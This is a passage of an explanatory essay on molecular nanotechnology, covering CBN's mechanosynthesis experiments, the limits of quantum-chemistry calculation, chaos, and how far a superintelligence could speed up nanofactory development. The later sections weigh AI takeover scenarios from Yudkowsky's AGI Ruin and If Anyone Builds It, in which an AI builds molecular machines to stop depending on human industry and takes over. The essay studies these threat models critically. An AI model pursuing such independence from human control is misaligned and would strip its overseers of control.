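CBN's project comes closest to testing whether money and labour were the obstacle, because it had funding and full-time staff. The team then removed hydrogen and placed carbon by mechanical force, which Freitas and Merkle had been asking for since 2006. This suggests that lack of effort had delayed the first steps. But those steps were hard even for a skilled team with money. The hydrogen results came out in late 2025, more than six years after the Canadian announcement and about 16 years after the work began.

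More money may not speed up every stage equally. It can pay fairly directly for literature reviews, software and better positioners, but it is less certain to produce a plan for getting from water-based systems to diamond. Marblestone warned that a secret, centralised project might discourage unplanned discoveries, and gave DNA origami as an example of one that had advanced the whole field.

### Forecasts without superintelligence

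Supporters' past forecasts have been too optimistic. By 2004 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix co-founded, had called a working fabricator within a decade "plausible". Jones called this highly implausible, and no such fabricator was built in that time.

In 2014, Drexler told GiveWell that success would be hard to rule out within ten years of starting a well-funded, well-focused programme with enough agreement on the route. Otherwise he expected it to take a long time. Phoenix thought a secret government project might take as little as ten years. Marblestone considered it extremely unlikely that the technology would pose risks such as international instability within ten years, and none has appeared. Moriarty guessed that, optimistically, microscopes might build small three-dimensional objects atom by atom in about 30 years (around 2044), but with no way to scale up.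 He thought advanced manufacturing extremely unlikely before then. GiveWell gave no date of its own and found little consensus on when, if ever, anyone would develop the technology.

Drexler's forecast is hard to check because the ten years start only when the right programme does. CBN had the focus and a good deal of money, but not the broad agreement he asked for. Its five-year project was supposed to commercialise the technology, but the results it published in 2026 were still laboratory demonstrations.

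CBN's largest published carbon pattern has 18 atoms and the arm in *Nanosystems* has about four million, so the number of atoms would have to double almost 18 times. That would take until about 2044 at one doubling a year, or until early 2031 at one every three months. One pattern is not enough to tell which rate is more realistic, and a large flat pattern would still not be a working arm.

Speed is also a problem. At the earlier rough estimate of seven minutes per atom, one microscope would need 53 years to place four million atoms. Automation could shorten this considerably. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. Such a system could save operators' time, but builders would still need reactions that work on diamond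 and reloadable tools.

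## Can calculation replace experiment?

A designer who could calculate the outcome of every reaction would need far fewer years at the microscope. Physicists have known the equation that governs electrons and atoms in ordinary matter since the 1920s. In principle, a computer could use it to work out which tools would release their loads and which parts would keep their shape before anyone makes them. In practice, the value of such calculations depends on whether they are accurate enough for the design.

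### What the 2006 review concluded

*Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of the National Research Council's review *A Matter of Size*, considered how well proposed molecular factories might perform. It concluded that researchers could calculate the factories' range of reactions, error rate, speed and energy efficiency on paper, but nobody could reliably say what values real machines would eventually reach. The quality and complexity of the products therefore "cannot be predicted with confidence". According to the committee, most scientists and engineers working at this scale also thought it was too early to try to predict this.

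The committee found the proposals hard to judge because experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. It placed Drexler's work outside both mainstream science, which looks for new knowledge, and mainstream engineering, which usually designs things people can build fairly soon. It noted that a computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it. It recommended funding researchers who could link experiments to the theoretical models, and suggested starting with basic steps that would be useful in their own right.

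### Designing with margins

Drexler had published an answer to such doubts 14 years earlier, in *Nanosystems*. A scientist studying a natural system has to predict what that system does, but an engineer can choose a system that would still work if the calculations were somewhat wrong. Drexler had argued in 1981 that protein designers could choose sequences whose folding is easy to predict, and *Nanosystems* applied the same idea to whole machines. Bridge builders similarly make a bridge strong enough for several times the expected load.

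For example, an arm needs a stiffness of about 27 newtons per metre to keep thermal misses along one axis below one in 10¹⁵ at room temperature. If the true stiffness might be 30% lower than the calculated one, the designer should aim for 39. The same approach works for a reaction that relies on an energy gap between the right and wrong products:

calculated gap needed = kT × ln(1/error rate) + possible error in the calculation

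At 300 kelvin, an error rate of one in 10¹⁵ requires an energy gap of 0.89 electronvolts. If the calculation could be wrong by 0.2 electronvolts, the designer should accept only reactions with a calculated gap of at least 1.09 electronvolts.

Drexler and the committee were partly answering different questions. The committee asked how well such machines would eventually perform. Drexler argued that they could perform at least as well as his cautious designs, a claim one could establish without knowing their maximum performance.

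However, wide margins make a designer reject reactions that would have worked. This does little harm if there are thousands of candidates, but it could be serious if Smalley was right that the list of reliable reactions is very short.

Margins also protect only against errors in quantities the designer has thought to calculate. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge could withstand a much stronger steady wind than the one that destroyed it in 1940, but its designers had not considered that the wind could make the deck twist back and forth until it broke. Similarly, a large energy gap between two products does not help if the atoms form a third product that nobody has considered.

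### One kilocalorie per mole

Chemists often give energies in kilocalories per mole. One kilocalorie per mole is 0.043 electronvolts for each molecule, and chemists call a calculation with an error no larger than this "chemically accurate". Even an error this small matters, because the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on its barrier:

change in rate = e^(error in barrier/kT)

At room temperature, an error of one kilocalorie per mole in the barrier makes the predicted rate wrong by a factor of about five, because e^(0.043/0.026) is a little over 5.

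| Error in the barrier | Error in the rate at 300 kelvin | Error in the rate at 77 kelvin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kcal/mol | 5 times | 690 times |
| 2 kcal/mol | 29 times | 470,000 times |
| 5 kcal/mol | 4,400 times | about 10¹⁴ times |

Cooling a machine reduces its errors but makes its reaction rates harder to predict. An arm can largely avoid this problem by pushing the parts together until the reaction barrier disappears. In CBN's hydrogen removal, the calculated barrier fell from about 1.2 electronvolts to zero over the last 0.1 nanometres. If the barrier fell steadily, an error of one kilocalorie per mole in its calculated height would move the point of reaction by less than 0.004 nanometres. The operators moved in steps of 0.05 nanometres, so they would not have noticed a shift that small.

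When the arm withdraws, though, two or more bonds are under tension. The designer needs to know which will break, and pushing harder does not settle that.

### Why exact answers cost so much

The equation for electrons is Schrödinger's equation, and its solution is a wavefunction. For a single electron, the wavefunction has one value at each point in space. A coarse grid with ten points in each direction has 1,000 points, so a computer can store the wavefunction as 1,000 numbers. Electrons repel each other, so with two of them the computer needs a value for every pair of positions, which makes a million. For N electrons on a grid with K points in each direction, it needs

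K^(3N) numbers

A water molecule has ten electrons and would take 10³⁰ numbers on this coarse grid. Electrons are identical, so many of these numbers are duplicates, but the total still grows exponentially with the number of electrons.

Chemists can do better by allowing the electrons only a limited set of wave patterns, called orbitals. They then need one number for each way of arranging the electrons among the orbitals. In 2024 Hong Gao and colleagues did the complete calculation for propane, which has three carbon atoms, using the smallest standard set of orbitals. It involved 1.3 trillion arrangements. Butane, which has one more carbon atom and two more hydrogen atoms, has about 11,000 times as many. Adamantane, the ten-carbon piece of diamond described earlier, has about 10³⁷. That is far too many for an ordinary computer to handle, and a diamond gear would have thousands of atoms.

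Chemists therefore use approximations. Coupled cluster, a popular method, ignores most of the ways in which many electrons influence one another at once. It is usually accurate to about one kilocalorie per mole for ordinary molecules. In its standard form, the computing time grows with the seventh power of the molecule's size, so a molecule twice as large takes 128 times as long. The method also becomes less reliable when a bond is half broken, which is often the most important moment in mechanosynthesis.

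Density functional theory needs much less computation. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the lowest energy of a group of electrons depends only on their density, meaning the number of electrons per unit volume at each point. On the coarse grid, the density takes only 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. A year later, Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham showed how to calculate the density and the energy. Their method replaces the real electrons with imaginary ones that do not repel each other but have the same total density. A single correction, called the exchange-correlation energy, must account for everything this leaves out.

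An exact formula for the correction exists in theory, but nobody knows it in a usable form, so researchers use approximations. A good one gives reaction barriers with an error of around two kilocalories per mole, and some popular older ones have errors at least twice as large. The computing time typically grows with the cube of the number of electrons.

### The case for pessimism

Calculating the band gap of a solid shows how much more computing time greater accuracy can require. The band gap is a range of energies that electrons in the solid cannot have, and it determines, for example, whether the material conducts electricity. The simplest version of density functional theory often gives half the true value or less. A method called GW is more accurate, but it takes longer, and its computing time grows faster with the number of electrons. If a computer needs one minute for the simple method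 and 100 minutes for GW on a material with 100 electrons, then for 10,000 electrons it would need about two years for the simple method and about 19,000 years for GW.

Even the slow method, GW, is not exact. A careful version that Mark van Schilfgaarde and colleagues tested in 2006 got the band gap of diamond wrong by about 8%. Nobody could guarantee an answer within 1% for a material that no one had measured. A cleverer designer might find a better method, but no law of nature ensures that a good enough one exists.

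The problem gets worse if one calculation depends on another. Someone who wants proteins to assemble themselves into a working factory has to predict how each protein folds, how the proteins fit together, how they respond to signals and what they then build. If a design involves 100 independent choices and the designer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all are right is 0.6%.

This argument is strong against a plan that has to work the first time without tests, but weaker against computer-aided design in general. An error of 8% in diamond's band gap is about 0.4 electronvolts out of 5.5, so the calculation still correctly shows that diamond is an insulator, which may be all the designer needs to know. A designer who needs an exact value has a harder task, as with Drexler's electrostatic motor, which relies on how strongly different materials hold their electrons where they touch.

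Designers can also use a fast, rough calculation to eliminate most of a thousand candidates, use a slower one to eliminate most of the rest, and test the few that remain by experiment. Materials scientists already work this way. The method greatly reduces the number of experiments needed but does not replace them.

### Which bond breaks?

In early work on tools for building diamond, one group simulated the same tool twice and got different results. The tool uses germanium atoms to hold a pair of carbon atoms. In the first simulation, it placed the pair on diamond only about 20% of the time, which worried Moriarty. In a later, more detailed simulation, it worked reliably. Nobody had made the tool, so no experiment could decide between the two results.

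CBN's carbon transfers provide a better test because calculations and experiments cover the same reaction. After the carbon pair bonds to a silicon atom on the probe, the operator pulls the tool and probe apart. This puts tension on the tool's germanium-carbon bond, the new carbon-silicon bond, and the bonds that hold the silicon atom in the surface. The carbon moves to the probe only if the germanium-carbon bond breaks.

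Cowie and colleagues calculated that the germanium bond was 0.06 electronvolts stronger than the new silicon bond, yet the germanium bond was nearly always the one that broke. Blue and colleagues used a somewhat different calculation and got 5.213 electronvolts for the germanium bond and 5.184 for the silicon bond, a gap of only 0.03. Both gaps, about 1.4 and 0.7 kilocalories per mole, are within the usual error of density functional theory. Blue and colleagues acknowledged that such a small difference, along with the simplicity of their model, made the product hard to predict.

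The silicon atom's own bonds also affect which bond breaks first. Blue and colleagues put each bond between two silicon atoms at 2.2 to 2.6 electronvolts, and a silicon atom at the surface has three of them. If all three had to break at once, that would take at least 6.5 electronvolts, and the germanium bond would probably break first. If they break one after another, each needs only about half as much energy as the germanium bond. The result therefore depends on exactly how the atoms move, which can't be worked out from bond energies alone. On bare silicon the tool often pulled out a silicon atom, but in the 351 attempts on the hydrogen-covered surface this seems to have happened only once.

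The redesigned tool, which has carbon in place of the germanium, pulled out a silicon atom in every trial. The change raised the calculated strength of the tool's bond to 5.488 electronvolts. That is 0.30 electronvolts (seven kilocalories per mole) more than the strength of the bond between carbon and silicon, a difference well outside the calculation's usual error. The team had expected the change to favour removing silicon.

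This is a good example of designing with a margin. The researchers could not predict which of two outcomes would occur when their energies were close, so they changed the tool to widen the gap. They also shortened the tool's legs, so the result is not quite a clean test of the bond energies. A gap of 0.30 electronvolts is still small by a factory's standards. If the two outcomes were at equilibrium at room temperature, the wrong one would occur about once in 130,000 operations.

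Even a perfect solution of Schrödinger's equation would not be enough, because the tool's three legs can attach to the silicon in several ways of similar energy. The simulation by Cowie and colleagues shows only one of them. Before calculating what a particular molecule will do, somebody has to find out how it is attached. Impurities in a crystal cause the same difficulty. A computer cannot work out their positions from the laws of physics alone, so somebody has to measure them or make a purer crystal.

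Some calculations find energy differences so large that errors in the method hardly matter. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the four-carbon chain has over 2 electronvolts less energy when it bridges the trough than in any other arrangement they considered. The method's likely error is too small to change that ranking. The experimental images fit this arrangement, although the team relied partly on simulations to interpret them.

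### What a hardness theorem shows

In 2009 the physicists Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved that finding the lowest energy of a group of interacting electrons can be extremely hard. They showed how to encode other difficult problems in the electrons by choosing the magnetic field at each location, so a fast method that worked for every such system would solve those problems too. These problems belong to a class called QMA, in which a quantum computer can check a proposed answer quickly but may not be able to find one. Most researchers expect that even quantum computers can't solve the hardest problems in the class quickly, though nobody has proved this.

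The theorem also limits density functional theory. An exact exchange-correlation formula that was quick to evaluate for every system would make the same hard problems quick to solve. Most researchers believe QMA-hard problems can't be solved quickly, and if they are right, no such formula exists.

But the theorem covers the worst cases, and it doesn't show that any particular useful molecule is one of them. Schuch and Verstraete built their hard cases for the proof, using magnetic fields that no machine part would need. Finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is also very hard in the worst case, even in simplified models, yet many real proteins fold in less than a second. Evolution kept proteins that fold easily, and an engineer can likewise choose parts that are easy to calculate.

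Physics also gives a reason to doubt that useful parts are among the worst cases. If a molecule settles into its lowest-energy state within a second in a laboratory, a large enough quantum computer could simulate the process in a reasonable time. A molecule whose lowest-energy state is too hard for any computer to find would probably not settle into that state either. And a part can be useful without being in its lowest-energy state, as diamond is.

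In 2023 Seunghoon Lee, Garnet Chan and colleagues looked for evidence that quantum computers would have an exponential advantage over ordinary ones in finding the lowest energies of molecules. They did not find it across chemistry in general, partly because the approximate methods chemists already use do well on many molecules. This suggests that the worst cases are not typical, though it does not prove that chemistry is easy to calculate.

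### Chaos

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, point out that chaos also limits prediction. Small uncertainties grow exponentially in a chaotic system, and no intelligence can measure the starting conditions perfectly, so none can predict such a system in detail for long.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks (5¹² is about 240 million). Measuring the ball's position 100 times more precisely makes fewer than three more bounces predictable.

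AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to stories in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, setting off a long chain of events that ends with nanofactories. It calls such plans ridiculous because the chain would pass through something chaotic somewhere along the way. That is a good objection to the plan, but it concerns predicting people and events, not whether a nanofactory would work or an engineer could design one.

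Several readers replied that a good planner avoids needing such predictions. One commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* wrote that an expert pinball player keeps the ball where the player can control it. Another expected a capable AI to choose plans that do not depend on unpredictable things. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the same reasoning would show that humans cannot plan either. It also gives an example of removing chaos by control. A double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) swings chaotically, but shaking it fast enough can hold it upright.

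Molecular machines contain chaotic motion. If two simulations of a liquid differ slightly in the starting position of one atom, the atoms soon follow completely different paths. But designers rarely need to know the path of each atom. They can use the formula for thermal spread to calculate the chance that an arm misses its target without tracking individual vibrations. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of relatively simple chaotic systems are often predictable, but warn of exceptions, such as systems that can settle into different kinds of behaviour depending on how they start. A part that could rearrange into any of several shapes might be one of these exceptions, which is another reason to use parts that can't rearrange.

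The disks on a pinball table magnify a small displacement, but a stiff arm acts as a spring that pulls its tip back towards the target. Heat keeps adding new errors, but the old ones shrink instead of growing with every operation. Chaos is therefore a stronger objection to machines that depend on long sequences of uncontrolled collisions than to machines that return to a known position after each step.

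### What AI models can predict

Machine learning has made some of these calculations much faster. In 2025 Meta, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and others released more than 100 million density functional calculations, on systems of up to 350 atoms, which took about six billion processor-hours to produce. An AI model trained on these examples can estimate a new molecule's energy thousands of times faster than the original method. But it also reproduces the errors of density functional theory, so its estimates are no more accurate.

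Researchers at Microsoft tried to improve the accuracy itself with their Skala model, also from 2025, which learned an exchange-correlation formula from more accurate calculations on small molecules. Its average error was about one kilocalorie per mole on a standard test of the energy needed to pull small molecules apart into atoms. On a wider set of tests, which included reaction barriers, it did about as well as the better conventional formulas. A low average error is less useful to a factory designer than a guaranteed limit on the error, because a tool pressed against a half-built diamond corner may be unlike anything in the training data.

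Progress with proteins has been more dramatic. In a 2020 competition, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein backbones to a typical accuracy of about 0.1 nanometres, less than the width of an atom. By 2025, AI could also design new proteins that worked. Martin Pacesa, Bruno Correia and colleagues reported that between 10% and 100% of their BindCraft system's designs attached to the intended target, depending on the target. The same year, Anna Lauko, David Baker and colleagues reported new enzymes whose measured structures matched the designs to within 0.1 nanometres.

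AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had measured over half a century. None of these systems solved Schrödinger's equation for a protein. Calculation replaced many new experiments by using earlier measurements. Nobody has a similar collection of measurements for diamondoid parts or for reactions between tools and diamond. Accurate calculations on small pieces could fill part of the gap, as they did for Skala. Diamond also has the advantage of being stiff and regular, so a finished part has far fewer possible shapes than a protein chain.

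Protein designers can also tolerate many failed designs. If 10% of designs work, testing 22 gives about a 90% chance of finding at least one that does, and laboratories can order that many proteins cheaply. The same success rate would be good enough for someone who could make and test each part separately, but useless if 100 different parts had to work on the first attempt. Nobody can yet make diamondoid parts to test.

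### Sorting the computing limits

| Limit | What it prevents | What remains possible | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the full wavefunction | Brute-force calculation for all but small molecules | Approximations; perhaps quantum computers | Specific to one method |
| Hardness theorem | A fast, exact method for every system, if the usual conjecture is true | Fast methods for the systems that designers choose | Mathematical limit on general methods |
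| Errors in approximate methods | Predicting the winner when two energies are close | Wide margins, better methods and experiments | Practical obstacle |
| Unknown details of a real sample | Predicting what that sample will do | Measuring it, or making purer materials | Practical obstacle |
| Chaos and thermal noise | Predicting the path of every atom for long | Predicting averages and error rates | Physical limit on prediction |

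All five limit what a designer can predict without limiting what a machine can do. People made steel for thousands of years before anyone could calculate why it was strong. If a designer cannot calculate whether a tool will release its carbon, an experimenter can make the tool and test it, as CBN did.

The limits of calculation matter most to someone who wants to go straight from a computer model to a working factory. Wide design margins could make many individual steps predictable, but the designer would also have to think of every way the whole factory could fail. Tests can reveal failures that nobody thought to calculate, and they are most useful when a mistake affects one part instead of a finished machine.

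## Which obstacles would a superintelligence still face?

A superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at every kind of intellectual work, would still have to obey the laws of physics. Heat would still shake its molecular arms, and a single tip would still take far too long to build anything visible. It might overcome the practical obstacles much faster than people do. Some of these mainly require thinking, such as choosing a design, but others require waiting for physical processes in a vacuum chamber.

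### Rival expectations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since around 2000, expects intelligence to matter most. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he uses molecular nanotechnology as his main example of how a capable enough AI could stop depending on human industry. The AI would design proteins that assemble into a first factory, which would then build machines out of stronger materials. He recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could predict protein folding without planet-sized computers, and says he has heard this less often since AlphaFold 2. That is a fair reply about folding, although AlphaFold 2 needed decades of experimental data.

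In the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat biology as a lower bound on what is possible, because evolution is a poor designer. It cannot easily make several changes at once. If a useful mechanism needs five genes, and a tenth of the population carries each one, only one organism in 100,000 has all five. A manipulator arm is useless until it is complete, so evolution would be unlikely to produce one even if engineers could build it easily. Evolution also relies on proteins, which hold their folded shapes mainly through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond.

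If Anyone Builds It describes developing such machines as "mostly like a cognitive challenge," and Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect testing to take very long. They present this as their best guess and say that their book's argument does not depend on it. The AI in the book's story takes over without general-purpose molecular manufacturing. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, tiny molecular machines appear in the ninth chapter, among guesses about technology close to the physical limits.

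A computational physicist who writes as titotal came to a very different view after consulting Philip Moriarty. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), titotal guessed that a Drexler-style nanofactory was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it was possible at all. AI could speed up the calculations and some of the microscope work, but people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and maintain equipment.

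Part of that assessment is out of date. titotal called research on diamond mechanosynthesis "fairly dead" and noted that nobody had managed to place even a few carbon atoms on diamond. CBN was already working on the problem and has since placed carbon on silicon. Moriarty's main point to titotal was that nobody had used scanning probes to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. That still holds, because CBN's carbon chains lie flat across a surface.

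In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler (2024) takes a position between these. He argues that AI has overcome the difficulty of designing proteins, which held up his 1981 plan for 40 years. But he adds that the chain of further developments "remains long" and includes several more generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck again, and AI to determine the rate of progress.

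In *MSEP* (2025), Drexler writes that barriers will fall once AI crosses critical thresholds of capability, but gives no date. He admits that nobody has described the later paths in detail, and compares this to seeing distant mountains without a map of the land in between. The post introduces free software for designing molecular machines, a project he helped steer. MSEP Foundation's *MSEP.one* (2025) invites users to build a Ferris wheel about 30 nanometres tall.

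Some critics argue that physics leaves little room to improve on living cells. They say that to pick one kind of molecule out of a mixture and react it selectively, a machine needs flexible molecules that change shape as they grip, and that these work best in water. Such a machine would already be very like a cell, and adding a rigid arm would achieve little.

This argument is strongest against a free-living machine that has to find its own food and make its own fuel. A factory that receives pure feedstock and electricity can do without most of a cell's chemistry. CBN's tool is rigid, and its operators detect each reaction from the electric current, although the critics also say a rigid tool cannot detect whether a reaction has happened unless it has a flexible part that changes shape.

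### Searching for designs

Greater intelligence would help most with design. A superintelligence could presumably quickly finish the parts of the Nanofactory Collaboration's list that need no new instruments, and compare far more tools and materials than human researchers have considered.

A superintelligence could also look for problems that appear only when parts work together. titotal describes one from a simulation of the germanium tool for placing pairs of carbon atoms. A single tool is stable, but two that met end to end would fuse, and a tool that touched another's side would pull hydrogen off it. A designer can keep the tools apart, but has to know about the problem before packing millions of them into a factory.

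Calculation would still leave some close decisions to experiment, as it did with CBN's germanium and silicon bonds. Yudkowsky mentions a theoretical limit on how much an experiment can teach. One bit of information, the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, can on average rule out no more than half of the remaining possibilities. To find the right one among N equally likely candidates therefore takes, on average, at least

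number of tests = log₂(N) / bits learned per test

Finding the right one among a million candidates takes at least 20 yes-or-no tests, even if they are perfectly chosen. Few real tests are that informative. If the designer is already 93% sure of each result, a test provides only about 0.37 bits on average, and the minimum rises to about 55 tests. A microscope image can provide many bits at once, which would reduce the number of tests needed.

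So a superintelligence might need far fewer experiments than people do. But the formula applies only if a working design is among the candidates. If every candidate shares a fault that nobody has thought of, the tests will eliminate all of them and the search will have to start again.

### Running the microscope

Computers can already do some of a microscope operator's work. In 2020 researchers at Jülich in Germany reported a program that learned by trial and error to peel single molecules off a silver surface. In 2022 a group at Aalto University in Finland used a program to arrange silver atoms into chosen patterns, and the Oak Ridge system reported in 2026 manipulates individual molecules. A superintelligence could probably make nearly all of an operator's decisions during an experiment.

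A superintelligence would still be limited by how fast the instrument can collect data. CBN's images of hydrogen sites used a current of 10 picoamperes, or about 62 million electrons a second. Electrons arrive at random, so measuring the current to within 1% requires about 10,000 of them, which takes 0.16 milliseconds. An image of 256 by 256 points at that precision needs at least ten seconds. An operator who knew where to look could measure 20 points in about three milliseconds instead. Better judgement can therefore make this step much shorter, but each point still takes the same time to measure.

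Repairing the probe takes longer. Moriarty told titotal that an operator working on silicon can often restore a damaged tip with a voltage pulse or by pushing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so the operator has to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Better methods can shorten such delays. CBN shaped its probes up to several thousand times faster once it began melting them.

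### Working out what happened

An experiment can fail because of the theory, the sample, the instrument or human error. titotal gives the example of a careless colleague who keeps contaminating the samples. An AI that compared every record in the laboratory might find the cause much sooner than a person would, but only if some record contained a clue.

A superintelligence could not recover information that its instruments did not collect. Blue and colleagues' images, for example, left the type of some carbon bonds uncertain. If two structures produce images that differ by less than the noise, telling them apart requires a different measurement. A superintelligence could choose that measurement well, but it would still have to wait for the result.

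A dispute over A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, shows how much interpretation matters. In 2023 its team reported that the robots had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Software identified the products from the way they scattered X-rays. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They argued that in many cases the software had mistaken a known compound with randomly mixed atoms for a new one with ordered atoms. Better reasoning about the same X-ray data could have prevented many of these errors.

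### Access to laboratories

titotal thinks that a superintelligence would face a dilemma. If it relied on people to do the experiments, they would work at human speed. If it wanted to avoid that, somebody would first have to build a specialised automated laboratory, which would also need people and would probably take more than a few years.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disputed both parts in a discussion below the article. He argued that people who only carry out instructions would not slow a project to the pace of ordinary human research. He also thought a million superintelligences with a country's cooperation might build the automated laboratory in less than a year, or a couple of years at most. Neither estimate rests on a detailed plan for such a laboratory.

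Existing automated laboratories are fastest at standard tasks. In 2020 a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a larger project, in which the AI model GPT-5 chose recipes for making a protein without living cells. Ginkgo's robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds. The best recipe cut the cost of making the protein to about 40% below the previous record. People still handled the reagents and helped improve the procedures.

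Those robots move small amounts of liquid between wells in a plastic plate, a task that companies have automated for decades. Mechanosynthesis requires somebody to prepare clean surfaces, load samples into a vacuum, and repair a microscope that works a few degrees above absolute zero. General-purpose robots could eventually take over this work. Until they do, a superintelligence would have to persuade or employ people with the right equipment, and its advice could make them much more productive.

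### Pure materials

A superintelligence could also find faster ways to make tool molecules, but each chemical reaction would still take time. Suppose a molecule requires ten reactions, each taking two days including purification. Running them one after another takes 20 days. A chemist could instead make the two halves of the molecule at the same time, with four reactions each, then use two more to join and finish them. This takes 12 days because only six reactions have to run in sequence. A faster reaction or a molecule that is easier to make would save more time.

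Early experiments need only tiny amounts of tool molecules. A milligram of a typical one contains around 10¹⁸ copies, and CBN uses one copy per operation. Purity is harder to achieve, since even a trace of a contaminant can ruin an experiment. The filter calculation showed that the minimum energy physically required for purification is small, so most of the cost comes from the equipment and from checking that the purification worked.

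### The part that cannot be hurried

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares use a shopping trip to explain how waiting limits the overall speedup. The trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopper still spends an hour choosing groceries, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast.

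Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a project consists of waiting that nobody can shorten, and all the other work becomes s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

However large s becomes, the speed-up can never exceed 1/f. The table applies this to a project that would take people 20 years.

| Share spent on fixed waiting | Other work 10 times faster | Other work 10,000 times faster |
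|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2 years | 2.4 months |
| 10% | 3.8 years | 2 years |
| 50% | 11 years | 10 years |

If 10% of a 20-year project is spent waiting for experiments that can't be sped up, an AI that worked 10,000 times faster than people would finish the other 18 years of work in about 16 hours. It would then spend two years waiting for the experiments. Making the AI even faster would save less than a day.

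Nobody has measured f for a nanofactory project, and estimates from past projects may be too low, because researchers often plan the next experiment or write a paper while the current one is running. Suppose a 20-year project keeps its researchers busy throughout, while its equipment runs half the time. The researchers are never idle, so f seems to be zero, but if an AI did all their work instantly, the equipment would still need ten years.

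### Can a better plan shorten the wait?

The formula treats f as fixed, but a planner can change it. The waiting in a project is roughly

waiting = number of rounds in sequence × time per round

where a round is a set of experiments whose results the planner needs before choosing the next set. Two years of waiting might consist of 100 rounds of about a week each. If better experiments reduced this to 25 rounds, and better equipment cut each round to two days, the wait would fall to 50 days.

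Running experiments in parallel can reduce the number of rounds. Ginkgo tested around 6,000 mixtures per round on average, so GPT-5 had to wait for results six times instead of 36,000. Smaller equipment can shorten each round. The time a molecule takes to drift grows with the square of the distance, so a small molecule in water takes about eight minutes to drift one millimetre but about 0.05 seconds to drift a hundredth of that distance.

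*If Anyone Builds It* gives several other ways to wait less, such as getting more out of old data or replacing a slow test with a faster one. A faster test would suit the error rates needed for a nanofactory. Confirming an equilibrium error rate of one in 10¹² at 300 kelvin would take around three trillion trials. At 600 kelvin the same reaction should go wrong about once in a million trials, so around three million would be enough. The experimenter could then calculate the rate at room temperature. This would work only if the parts survived the heat and the same kind of error was the most common at both temperatures.

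Yudkowsky and Soares also mention the Human Genome Project. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. This is good evidence that people can shorten the experimental part of a project while it is under way. But the project took 13 years, partly because engineers first had to develop and build the faster machines.

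Their other main example is general relativity. They argue that careful thinkers could tell Einstein's theory was right before the 1919 eclipse confirmed it, because it already explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. But Einstein was looking for the correct laws, while the designer of a nanofactory already has them and needs facts about particular surfaces and tools. Existing data can supply those facts only if somebody has studied similar surfaces and tools.

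The delay between generations of machines may be the hardest to remove. Drexler expects several generations between today's proteins and the final factory, and each has to work before it can build the next. If five generations each needed 20 week-long rounds of experiments, the work would take nearly two years. With four two-day rounds per generation, it would take 40 days. Running more experiments at once can reduce the number of rounds within a generation, but it can't test parts that no existing machine can make.

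Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the need for experiments may slow an AI down, though they think much less than most people imagine. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that failing a million times at building nanotechnology would be too expensive. A successful designer would therefore have to learn mostly from other problems and succeed at this one in relatively few attempts, which he expects a superintelligence could do. AI's success with proteins only partly supports that expectation, because failed proteins are cheap to test.

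### Possible, achievable and fast

People who argue about AI and nanotechnology often combine three claims: that the technology is possible, that a superintelligence could develop it, and that it could do so quickly or unnoticed. Evidence for one claim can have very little bearing on the others.

The thermal noise calculations, the existence of ribosomes and CBN's carbon transfers all bear on whether the technology is possible. Kokotajlo put the chance that physics allows a general-purpose, self-copying diamondoid nanofactory at about 80%, and at 95% if it could use any material. titotal gave the diamondoid version between 0 and 10%, because a single unworkable step would ruin the process. But titotal was more than 95% confident that some self-replicating machine more impressive than bacteria is possible, so the two disagreed mostly about whether physics allows the diamondoid version.

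titotal's argument about a single bad step is too strong if a designer can replace that step with another. CBN's team replaced an unpredictable step with a reliable one, although the new step did a different job. A fixed factory with outside supplies is also an easier target than the self-copying machine that both men were discussing.

To test the second claim, Kokotajlo imagined a galactic empire of superintelligences with a million years to develop the technology. He and titotal agreed that the empire would almost certainly succeed if the technology was possible. This follows almost directly from the assumption, because an empire with so much time and equipment could make and test a vast number of designs. It is little evidence of what a superintelligence on Earth could do with existing laboratories.

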